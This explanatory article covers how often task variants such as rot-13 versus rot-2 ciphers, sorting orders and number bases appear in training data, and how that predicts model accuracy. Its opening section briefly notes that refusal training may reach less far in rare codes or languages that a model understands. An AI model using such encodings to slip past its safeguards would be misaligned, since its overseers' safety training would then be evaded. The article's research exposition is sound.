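# How Often a Task Appears in Training Data, How Well Language Models Perform It, and What This Predicts About the Reach of Alignment Training

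## What task frequency is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to text, so people can use the same model to translate, write code and do sums. Models often carry out a common version of a procedure well and a rare version badly, even when the rare version is no harder. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could decode a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet but not one that shifts every letter by 2. The usual explanation is that GPT-4 learned largely from web text, where the 13-place cipher is common and the 2-place one is rare.

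The same explanation also matters for safety. Teaching a model to decline harmful requests takes far less text than teaching it its skills, so there may be languages and codes that a model understands but in which its safe behaviour is weaker. Both the explanation and this concern depend on how often a task occurs in the model's training text, which is hard to determine.

### Pretraining and what follows it

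A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The model then predicts the next token throughout the text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. In this process, a model learns about ciphers only because some of the text uses or explains them.

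A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or hold anything back. Developers therefore add alignment training, which uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to make it helpful, honest and safe, and in particular to make it refuse harmful requests. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models, so for these one can see how much smaller the later phases are. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, list 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion for an intermediate stage and 1.6 billion for everything after that. Pretraining is thus larger than the final stage by a factor of about 2,900. The 1.6 billion tokens also include worked mathematics, so the part that concerns safety is smaller still. (Token counts do understate the final stage somewhat,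 because in reinforcement learning a model also trains on answers that it writes itself.)

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the cipher example in *Embers of Autoregression*. They conjecture from this difference in length that pretraining shapes a model's basic nature more than later tuning does, and they leave the effects of later tuning for future work.

### Task variants

A task variant is one version of a procedure whose versions differ in a single setting. Examples are a shift cipher with a particular shift and addition in a particular number base. A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, replaces each letter with the one *n* places later in the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. The cipher with shift *n* is usually called rot-*n*, short for "rotate by *n*".

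Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. Encoding then turns letter number *x* into (*x* + *n*) mod 26, where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, and decoding turns it back with (*x* − *n*) mod 26. For the word *cat* this gives:

| | c | a | t | Encoded word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter number | 2 | 0 | 19 | |
| rot-2: add 2 | 4 (e) | 2 (c) | 21 (v) | ecv |
| rot-13: add 13 | 15 (p) | 13 (n) | 32 − 26 = 6 (g) | png |

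Shift ciphers let a researcher vary how common a task is while keeping its difficulty nearly the same. Rot-2 and rot-13 use the same algorithm with a different shift, *n*. Decoding *ecv* from rot-2 means subtracting 2 from each letter number. Decoding *png* from rot-13 means subtracting 13 and adding 26 wherever the result is negative, so *g* gives 6 − 13 = −7, then 19, which is *t*. A person who can read rot-13 can also read rot-2, perhaps slightly faster because there is less counting. But members of puzzle forums post hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads them by accident, and rot-2 has no such use.

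A model can answer a question about a cipher directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, such as "e becomes c, c becomes a, v becomes t", which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can raise accuracy a good deal, so a fair comparison between two variants has to allow them for both or for neither.

### Tasks, terms and answers

Task frequency is how often the pretraining text illustrates a task variant. McCoy and colleagues express it as the probability that a randomly selected sample of text illustrates the task. They estimate that rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as rot-2.

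Term frequency is how often the items in a question appear in the training data, not how often the procedure for answering it does. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked models to multiply by 24 and by 23. The procedure is the same, but 24 occurs more often in text than 23 does. The researchers counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits in the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. They also counted how often numbers occur within five words of each other, such as 23 and 18, or 23 and 414 (the product of 23 and 18). Even the less frequent numbers in their tests occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

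Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question. In the cipher tests of McCoy and colleagues, one answer might be "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and another "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Decoding either from rot-13 takes the same steps, but only the first resembles anything people write. Researchers can measure output probability by recording the probability that a separate language model assigns to the answer. For numerical answers, they can simply count how often each number appears in text. If the task is to count the letters in a list, "30" is a more probable answer than "29" because people write it more often.

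In that last case, the frequency of a term and the probability of an output are nearly the same, which is one reason people confuse them. But task frequency, term frequency and output probability are distinct. Decoding the sentence about the jungle of dogs from rot-13 is a common task with an improbable answer, and multiplying 23 by 18 is a common task on a less common term. An experiment to isolate task frequency has to hold term frequency and output probability constant. Ciphers make this easy because the same sentence can be the answer under all 25 shifts.

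### Counting when the training data are secret

None of these quantities is directly available for the best-known models. OpenAI did not release the training data for GPT-3 or GPT-4, and disclosure has not improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually on how much they disclose, lists training data among the topics on which companies are least open. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

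So researchers count in public text instead and assume that it resembles the secret text. The Pile is one such stand-in. Another is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a filtered collection of web pages. There remains the difficulty that nobody labels a passage as an instance of sorting or deciphering. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted phrases that people use when they talk about a task. In C4 they found "in alphabetical order" 95,942 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, and concluded that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common. (Their appendix prints the larger count as 95,492, which leaves the ratio where it was.)

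This ratio compares how often the tasks are named, which can differ from how often they are done. Writers don't need to say that a book's index is alphabetical, but they usually have to say when they sort from *z* to *a*, so the true ratio of alphabetical to reverse alphabetical sorting may well exceed 150. Smaller ratios are less reliable. C4 contains "in descending order" 31,378 times and "in ascending order" 21,562 times, but McCoy and colleagues suspect that writers more often leave ascending order unnamed. If they are right, the two orders may be equally common, or ascending order may even be more common.

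For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues had to do much of the work by hand. They searched C4 for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher" and the names of all 25 shifts, then checked the hits, because some names have other meanings (ROT2, for example, is also a gene). They counted each document once, no matter how many encoded messages it contained, and included documents with none. This is a weakness, because a model presumably learns more from a page of decoded messages than from a passing mention of Julius Caesar. They also tried searching for the encoded words themselves, but got too many false hits. With a shift of 25, *stop* becomes *rsno*, which also appears in C4 as the abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. In rot-13, *cat* becomes *png*, the name of an image format, as the table above shows.

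A corpus used as a stand-in for a model's training data may not resemble that data. One modest check is to count in two corpora and compare. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds *-ay*, and its variants differ in the ending they give to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found the endings *-way*, *-ay*, *-yay* and *-hay* 32, 22, 12 and 9 times in C4, and 68, 46, 26 and 8 times in the Pile. The ranking is the same, although the share of *-hay* in C4 is more than double its share in the Pile. A survey of speakers that Vaux and Nevins published in 2003 found that *-ay* was much more common than *-way*, so online text does not simply reflect what people say.

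Agreement between two public corpora is only weak evidence about a third, secret corpus. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility of a mismatch because GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common shift in C4. Rot-13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in explanatory articles, and OpenAI may have used a different mixture of these sources. Public corpora also become outdated. The Pile, for example, contains no text from after 2020. Counts of web pages also miss synthetic data, which is training text that developers generate with other models. If a company generated a million exercises in rot-2, the task would become common in its own model's training data, but its count in C4 would not change. For current models, this may be the most serious gap, since outsiders cannot estimate its size.

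When a developer publishes a model but keeps its training data secret, researchers can still estimate some frequencies from the model itself. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how well a simple linear formula approximates a model's internal step from a subject to a fact about it, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". From this they could predict roughly how often a term had occurred in the pretraining data, even for a model trained on a different corpus from the one used to fit the predictor. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on GPT-4. It estimates how often names appear in factual statements, and nobody has yet shown that it works for procedures.

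### Searching fully open corpora

When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it directly instead of guessing how well a stand-in matches it. The tools for doing so have improved quickly. Most use an old idea called a suffix array, which sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, so that all occurrences of a phrase end up side by side. A program can then count the phrase by finding its first and last occurrences, and the time this takes grows very slowly with the size of the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) applied the method to 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrank the index to 44% of the size of the text and put 46 terabytes online for anyone to search, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025. Counting a short phrase takes under half a second, so a reader can now repeat the count of sorting orders on far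 more text than C4 holds.

OLMoTrace also covers alignment data, since it searches everything a particular model was trained on. Merullo and colleagues counted how often terms had appeared in a model's training data by each point in its training. Their program searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, using the same fixed-length sequences the model was trained on, and took about a day on 900 processors. Counting over whole documents gave totals that were only slightly too high. *The COUNT* (2026) tabulated sequences of up to six tokens across all of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the open model Olmo 3. Six tokens are enough for the name of a sorting order, but not for a worked example of a cipher.

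Even with open data, a task's count depends on the wording of the search phrase. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) found in *SoftMatcha 2* that a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens contained "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. One letter changes the count by a factor of 114, nearly as large as the ratio between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. A ratio based on one phrase for each task therefore deserves less confidence than its size suggests, and anyone who uses one should try several wordings. The search program of Yoneda and colleagues helps by also returning phrases made of similar words, but it works word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

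The problem is worse for whole tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same task as a known test question in different words. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, picked out the passages closest to each question, and had another language model judge whether the task was the same. Every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, had at least one such passage. No single standard filter for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the passages they found. Xu and colleagues, matching exact strings in other corpora, had flagged at most 1.4% of the MBPP exercises they checked. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Spiesberger and colleagues also accept a passage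 that poses a more general version of the exercise. But counting strings can clearly miss most of the times a task appears in training data. Searching by meaning takes so much computation that Spiesberger and colleagues could cover only 1% of the pretraining text.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. To measure how often ordinary addition appears, they searched an open corpus for strings of the form "*x* + *y* =". They treated the count as a lower bound because the search misses additions written in words, such as "three plus four makes seven". For their main experiments, they inserted invented tasks into the pretraining text at rates they chose, so they didn't have to estimate the frequencies.

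## Ciphers and other text manipulations

Neural networks, including language models, generally do better at a task the more examples of it they have trained on. In pretraining, the number of examples depends on how often people write them down. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would do better on a common variant of a task than on a rare one, even when the rare one is no more complex, and they tested this by comparing rot-13 with rot-2.

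This prediction is bold because every shift uses the same procedure, so a model that had learned it from pages about rot-13 could apply it to rot-2 without having seen a rot-2 message in training. A large gap in performance between the two would suggest that the model had learned something narrower.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare variants are harder for models, not that models can't do them. To test this claim, treating both variants the same way matters more than how well the model does, so they used the simplest method and asked for the answer directly, without a chain of thought.

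### Shift ciphers

The researchers took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and encoded them with each of the 25 possible shifts. They then asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt stated the shift and showed one sentence with its encoded form, so the models didn't have to work out which cipher had been used.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and 51% in rot-13. It decoded less than 3% in each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% in rot-2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the rot-13 sentences and none in any other shift. The three shifts GPT-4 decoded best are also the three most common in C4. Writers who explain shift ciphers often choose rot-1 because it is the simplest example, or rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it.

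Inherent difficulty does not explain these results. GPT-4 decoded rot-1 and rot-3 well, and anyone who can move a letter back by one place and by three can also move it back by two, as rot-2 requires. If the size of the shift mattered, small shifts should be easier, since they take less counting and fewer letters wrap around from *a* to *z*. Rot-13 does have the advantage that a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, because 13 is half of 26 and both directions give the same result. But GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3, which lack this advantage, than on rot-13.

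Scoring whole sentences can also exaggerate small differences in accuracy. Suppose a sentence has 50 letters and a model's errors are independent. If the model gets each letter right 99% of the time, it will decode about 61% of such sentences perfectly (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 93% per letter, it will decode under 3%. A modest loss of reliability could thus look like a total failure, and some of GPT-4's errors on rare shifts do keep much of the original. In rot-2, it turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." But occasional errors on single letters would not explain other answers, which had almost nothing to do with the message. In rot-8, for example, "But this time, there may also be another reason" became "Say what you, think and then be silent."

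Oddly, of the three shifts that GPT-4 decoded well, it did worst on rot-13, the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training text has a different mixture of sources, which could explain this. But GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, could decode only rot-13, which makes that explanation less convincing. Unless the two models were trained on very different text, the mixture alone would not reverse the order. GPT-4's scores on the three shifts also fall as the shift gets larger, so difficulty may have had some effect among the shifts that were common enough in its training text for it to learn, though three data points are too few to settle this.

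A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests for the journal version of *Embers of Autoregression*, adding Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. They also replaced rot-2 with rot-12 as the rare cipher to compare with rot-13. This comparison is tighter because the two shifts differ by a single place, while rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12.

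Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had a more general method than the other models, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on shift ciphers. Meta and Google presumably also trained on web text that contained rot-13, so models do not always learn a task that is common in their training data.

McCoy and colleagues also let GPT-4 write out its steps before answering. Its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts than on rare ones.

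### Pig Latin, acronyms and sorting

Results from a single family of ciphers might reflect some peculiarity of ciphers, so the 2023 study also included other text manipulations. McCoy and colleagues invented a variant of Pig Latin called Boar Etruscan, which adds *-uv* where Pig Latin adds *-ay*, so *main* becomes *ainmuv* instead of *ainmay*. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

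This comparison is less well controlled than the one between shifts. The decoded sentence is the same whatever the shift, but answers in Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan differ, and a sentence full of words ending in *-uv* is less probable as text than one full of words ending in *-ay*. The researchers' statistical tests generally allowed for the probability of the answer, but translation back into English is the better check because the answers are then the same. GPT-4 again did better on Pig Latin in this direction. GPT-3.5 did too, but the difference could be due to chance.

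The researchers also tested five variants of Pig Latin, which turn *and* into *andway*, *anday*, *andyay*, *andhay* or *andsay*. They had found the first four in the Pile, but not the *-say* variant. For both GPT models, accuracy in writing Pig Latin rose with the frequency of the ending. GPT-4 scored 42% with the most common ending and 23% with a rare one, even though most words in a sentence are the same in every variant. When translating Pig Latin back into English, neither model showed significant differences between variants, perhaps because an unfamiliar ending is easier to remove than to produce.

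The gap was widest for acronyms. Models had to spell a word from the first letters of seven words, a common task, or from the second letters, a rare one. The first letters of *revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle* spell RESPOND, as do the second letters of *prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice*. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time with first letters and 3% with second letters.

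Tokenization does not seem to explain the gap. A model receives a word such as *prequel* as one or more tokens rather than as a row of letters, so it might lack information about the word's second letter. But when McCoy and colleagues asked the models to spell 1,000 words that each consist of a single token, GPT-4 made one mistake, writing *backend* with an *e* in place of the *a*, and GPT-3.5 made two, not counting some misplaced hyphens. Differences in length could not have caused the gap either, because the lists in the two tasks had the same numbers of tokens and letters and the same correct answers.

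So the models could spell words. But a model that can list a word's letters in order may still have trouble picking out the second letter without writing down the first, and the spelling test did not measure this. The acronym result is therefore weaker evidence about frequency than the cipher result, even though its gap is bigger.

Sorting has the best control. Given lists of 10 to 20 words, GPT-4 put 80% of them correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. GPT-3.5 managed 76% and 15%. Perhaps any list is harder to sort backwards. To find out, the researchers had the models sort numbers, for which C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often:

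| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 76% | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 15% | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 58% | 80% |

Neither model showed a significant difference between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. Descending order is thus no harder for these models in general, and their trouble sorting words in reverse alphabetical order seems to come from how rare that order is.

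The study compared seven pairs of common and rare variants, including a pair of arithmetic formulas, and both models did substantially better on the common variant in every pair. In the 2024 tests, all five models did better on first-letter acronyms and alphabetical order. People also do better at tasks they have practised. McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that the gaps would be smaller, since a person can keep the rule in mind and apply it step by step.

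### Morse code, Atbash and Bacon's cipher

Later studies tested a wider range of encodings. Encodings differ in more ways than shifts do, so their frequency is harder to separate from their other properties. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) took 501 texts, including quotations, news headlines and medical advice, encoded them in nine ways and gave them to seven models. Here the models had to recognise the encoding as well as undo it.

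Four of the nine encodings are useful for studying frequency. The Caesar cipher, in its traditional form, shifts each letter three places forward in the alphabet. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *z* and *b* becomes *y*. Morse code uses dots and dashes, and Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with a group of five As and Bs. The table shows how many times more tokens each encoding takes than plain English in GPT-4's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It also shows the share of texts that each of four models decoded exactly after seeing one example of the encoding.

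| | Tokens compared with plain text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift 3) | 2.5 times | 99% | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Atbash | 2.4 times | 90% | 17% | 28% | 88% |
| Morse code | 6.9 times | 95% | 86% | 56% | 88% |
| Bacon's cipher | 7.9 times | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o decoded nearly all the Morse code they were given but almost none of the text in Bacon's cipher. Long strings of tokens don't explain the difference, because the two encodings lengthen a text by similar factors. On a similarity measure that gives partial credit, where random guesses score about 0.19 and a perfect answer scores 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.20 on Bacon's cipher when given no example. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to Morse code being abundant in pretraining text and Bacon's cipher being rare.

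That is plausible, but some of the contrast may come from missing gaps and a limit on answer length rather than from frequency. Morse code has gaps between letters, while the sample of Bacon's cipher that Maskey and colleagues print is one unbroken run of As and Bs, so miscounting one group of five makes everything after it wrong. They also limited every answer to 1,536 tokens. The average Bacon text takes about 760, so a model that copied the text once and then split it into groups would have had little room left to decode it. Morse code takes almost as many tokens, but a model that knows it well can decode it without copying it out.

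Caesar and Atbash are a better pair to compare. Both replace each letter with one other letter, both take about 2.4 times as many tokens as plain text, and Atbash, like rot-13, undoes itself. Given no examples, GPT-4o decoded 66% of the Caesar texts and 12% of the Atbash texts. Token count can't explain this gap, and neither can the difficulty of finding the key, since Atbash has only one form while a Caesar cipher could have any of 25 shifts. The most likely explanation is still that Caesar appears more often in training data, although Maskey and colleagues infer this from general knowledge and did not count the two ciphers in a corpus.

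For the same pair, the gap also varies between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled both ciphers well, and so did o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a long chain of thought. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded only 4% of the Caesar texts and none of the Morse code, although these are two of the most familiar encodings.

### Inferring the rule from examples

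*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out a cipher's rule from examples, whereas the prompts in the 2023 tests always stated the rule. Each model sees three texts with their encoded forms and has to decode a fourth. The test uses 262 texts that imitate private data, such as a sentence with a name and a passport number, and encodes each with nine ciphers, which makes 2,358 problems. An answer has to match the original character for character.

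Some of the ciphers are old, such as the Polybius cipher, which replaces each letter with its row and column in a grid, and the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters by varying amounts set by a keyword. The researchers created three others. The first three models in the table are chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, and the last two are reasoning models. The figures are percentages of texts decoded.

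| Cipher | GPT-4o (August 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 38 | 32 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash | 3 | 15 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| Polybius | 0 | 2 | 73 | 44 | 79 |
| Vigenère | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Text reversed | 25 | 28 | 64 | 11 | 15 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| DualAvgCode (new) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 50 |
| ParityShift (new) | 1 | 1 | 58 | 13 | 12 |
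| WordShift (new) | 8 | 8 | 39 | 8 | 30 |
| Average | 9 | 10 | 45 | 26 | 41 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fit the pattern seen in 2023. They decoded a fair share of the rot-13 and reversed text but very little else. Both decoded much more of the rot-13 than of the Atbash.

The other columns fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 58% of the texts in ParityShift, which changes each character according to whether its code number is odd or even. Li and colleagues designed this cipher themselves, so it can hardly have appeared often in the training data, yet the model did far better on it than on swapping neighbouring characters. The reasoning model o1 did better on Atbash and Polybius than on rot-13, which is the reverse of what their frequencies would suggest. Its 50% on DualAvgCode is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues modelled that cipher on the puzzle OpenAI used to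 introduce o1.

The Vigenère cipher is among the best known in history, and many pages explain it, but every model that Li and colleagues tested scored below 8% on it. To solve it from examples, a model has to find the keyword as well as the rule. Frequency evidently helps much less when a task is this demanding. The comparison of shifts is informative because it leaves out such differences in difficulty.

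In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues named the algorithm in the prompt, so the models had to apply the rule but not find it. DeepSeek-R1 gained about 32 percentage points, o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, gained about 14, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5. So DeepSeek-R1 could often carry out a decoding that it had failed to identify. A model that scores low on this kind of benchmark may still be able to decode the text once it knows the rule.

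o1-mini also did worse on longer texts, falling from 34% at about 70 characters to 17% at about 180, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to 48%. Under exact scoring, a model that makes errors at a steady rate per letter will probably score lower on longer texts, so Claude's stable score suggests that it made few such errors and failed mainly because it could not decode some ciphers at all. Most models did worse when the researchers added noise to the plaintext, because they had been filling in likely words instead of decoding every letter.

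### Which gaps have closed

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (May 2025) reported that widely used models struggled with Caesar ciphers. It proposed these ciphers as a good test because memorised answers are of little use on them. By then, however, some models had become good at rare shifts if they could write out their steps.

The clearest figures come from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which mainly studies having a model write its own instructions for a task. One of its tests was to decode 625 seven-letter words, 25 for each of the 25 shifts of a shift cipher. With a short task description and a chain of thought, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. The reasoning model o3-mini decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting.

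These are averages over all shifts, but they limit how large the gap between common and rare shifts can be. If GPT-4o made no mistakes on rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13, it must have decoded (25 × 79.5 − 300) / 22 ≈ 77% of the words in the other 22 shifts. The same calculation gives 98.2% for o3-mini, so its average accuracy on the rare shifts was less than 2 percentage points below its accuracy on the common ones. For o3-mini on this task, the gap that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4 had almost disappeared.

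The two studies are not directly comparable. A seven-letter word offers far fewer chances for error than a sentence, and Chen and colleagues used the words most probable as text. The chain of thought also accounts for some of the improvement. Other models in the same test decoded far fewer words. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) decoded 44% of them, and the 8-billion-parameter version decoded less than 1%.

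When the prompt contained instructions that the model had written for itself, the weaker models also improved more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. Chen and colleagues think that these instructions reminded the model to wrap around at the end of the alphabet. If so, the models struggled with rare shifts partly because they lacked an explicit statement of the procedure, which they could use when they had it. On rot-10, however, GPT-4o often confused the positions of *s* and *t*, the 19th and 20th letters, and its accuracy fell with the new instructions.

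The leading models of 2026 can solve much harder cipher problems. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mostly from competitions to choose official encryption standards. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack. The benchmark does not compare common variants with rare ones, so it does not show whether frequency still affects how well these models decode text without running programs. In practice, a model that can run programs can easily decode a shift cipher, because a few lines of code work for every shift. McCoy and colleagues observed in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

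Models still depend more on familiarity when they must recognise an encoding without being told what it is. In an informal test on the blog Invent with Python (April 2026), DeepSeek-V3 was given a message in rot-13 with no explanation. It suggested rot-13 straight away in its chain of thought, describing it as a common shift cipher, and read the message correctly. Starting with that guess would have helped less if the message had been in rot-12.

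Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such first guesses by giving three small open models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would assign equal probability to all 26 shifts, from 0 to 25. None of the three did. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger version concentrated on a single one, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with Caesar's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its guesses more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. Some numbers are more common in text than others, though, so a bias towards a particular number could produce the same result as familiarity with a particular cipher.

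Two studies from 2026 removed the remaining clues by enciphering languages other than English. In *Rashid* (2026), a model had to undo a cipher without knowing the source language or the list that determined which letter replaced which. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, and Polish was the only language it often guessed correctly. This task is much harder than rot-2, and most people would fail at it too.

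*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) covered 127 languages and more recent models. Google's Gemma 4 named 64% of the languages in their ordinary spelling and none in cipher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still named 3–4% in cipher, all of them well-known European languages such as Italian. The models also had to answer questions about each language's grammar from enciphered sentences paired with English translations. Gemma 4's accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points when it received 128 pairs instead of 16. When the researchers shuffled the 128 pairs so that the translations no longer matched, its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Gemma 4 therefore got some information from text in languages it could not identify.

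## Arithmetic and number bases

Researchers can make a familiar arithmetic task rarer by keeping the operation and either choosing less common numbers or writing the numbers in a less common base. Only changing the base produces a new task variant, so the two kinds of experiment support different conclusions.

### Common and uncommon numbers

Razeghi and colleagues tested three open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. A typical question was "What is 23 times 18?", usually preceded by 2 to 16 solved examples. The first number was below 100 and among the most frequent in the Pile, and the second ran from 1 to 50. The researchers ranked the first numbers by frequency in the Pile, then subtracted GPT-J's accuracy on the least frequent tenth from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

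They did the same for conversions between units of time, but ranked the numbers by how often each appears near the unit's name, for example how often 24 appears near "hours".

| GPT-J's task | Solved examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap between most and least frequent tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 36% | 78 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88% | 17 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58% | 83 points |
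| Hours to minutes | 16 | 43% | 80 points |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 points |

When the researchers ranked multiplications by how often the first number occurs near the correct answer, the gap grew to 90 points. GPT-J may therefore have recalled many products instead of working them out. Extra examples helped mainly with common numbers. In one version, # replaced the word "times", so GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 3% to 11% and widened the gap from 14 points to 40.

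Part of the gap probably arises because the most common numbers tend to be small or round, and such numbers are easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed confounders. Neighbouring numbers make a safer comparison. The gap between them was smaller but still large, with GPT-J over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

The conversion from decades to years is the useful exception. It only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and with eight examples GPT-J made almost no mistakes on common or uncommon numbers. Once a model has a rule that it can apply reliably, it apparently doesn't need to have seen the particular number often. (The researchers add that they may simply have counted the wrong phrases for this task.)

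All these results concern term frequency, not task frequency. The accuracy gap between 23 and 24 suggests that GPT-J had no dependable general method of multiplication, but it doesn't show what happens when the method itself is rare, as it is for addition in base 9.

### Addition in other bases

In base 10, each place in a number is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 57 means 5 × 9 + 7 = 52, and the only digits are 0 to 8. Bases above 10 use letters for the extra digits. In base 16, A is ten, B is eleven, and so on up to F for fifteen.

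The usual procedure for adding is the same in every base. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) set it out formally in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*. Let *n*ⱼ and *m*ⱼ be the digits in place *j*, counting from the right, and let *c*ⱼ be the carry into that place, which is 0 for the rightmost place. In base *b*, the sum's digit in place *j* is (*n*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ) mod *b*, and the carry into the next place is 1 if *n*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ is at least *b* and 0 otherwise.

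To add 57 and 46 in base 9, we start on the right. 7 + 6 is 13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. On the left, 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, which is one nine and 1 left over, so we write 1 and carry 1. The answer is 114. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 52 + 42 = 94 and 114 in base 9 is 81 + 9 + 4 = 94.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in five bases, with 1,000 problems in each. They call addition in an unusual base a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task with one usual condition changed. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

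A model might also fail because it ignores the instruction and adds in base 10. To check this, the researchers asked models which number follows a given one. In each base, half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the highest digit, so the last digit resets to 0, and half used numbers ending in 0. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 is counting in base 10.

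The table shows GPT-4's results and, for comparison, the answer to 57 + 46 in each base. The last row gives the model's accuracy when the prompt also contained 16 sums worked out step by step.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 + 46 | 125 | 114 | 103 | A2 | 9D |
| Next number (the check) | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
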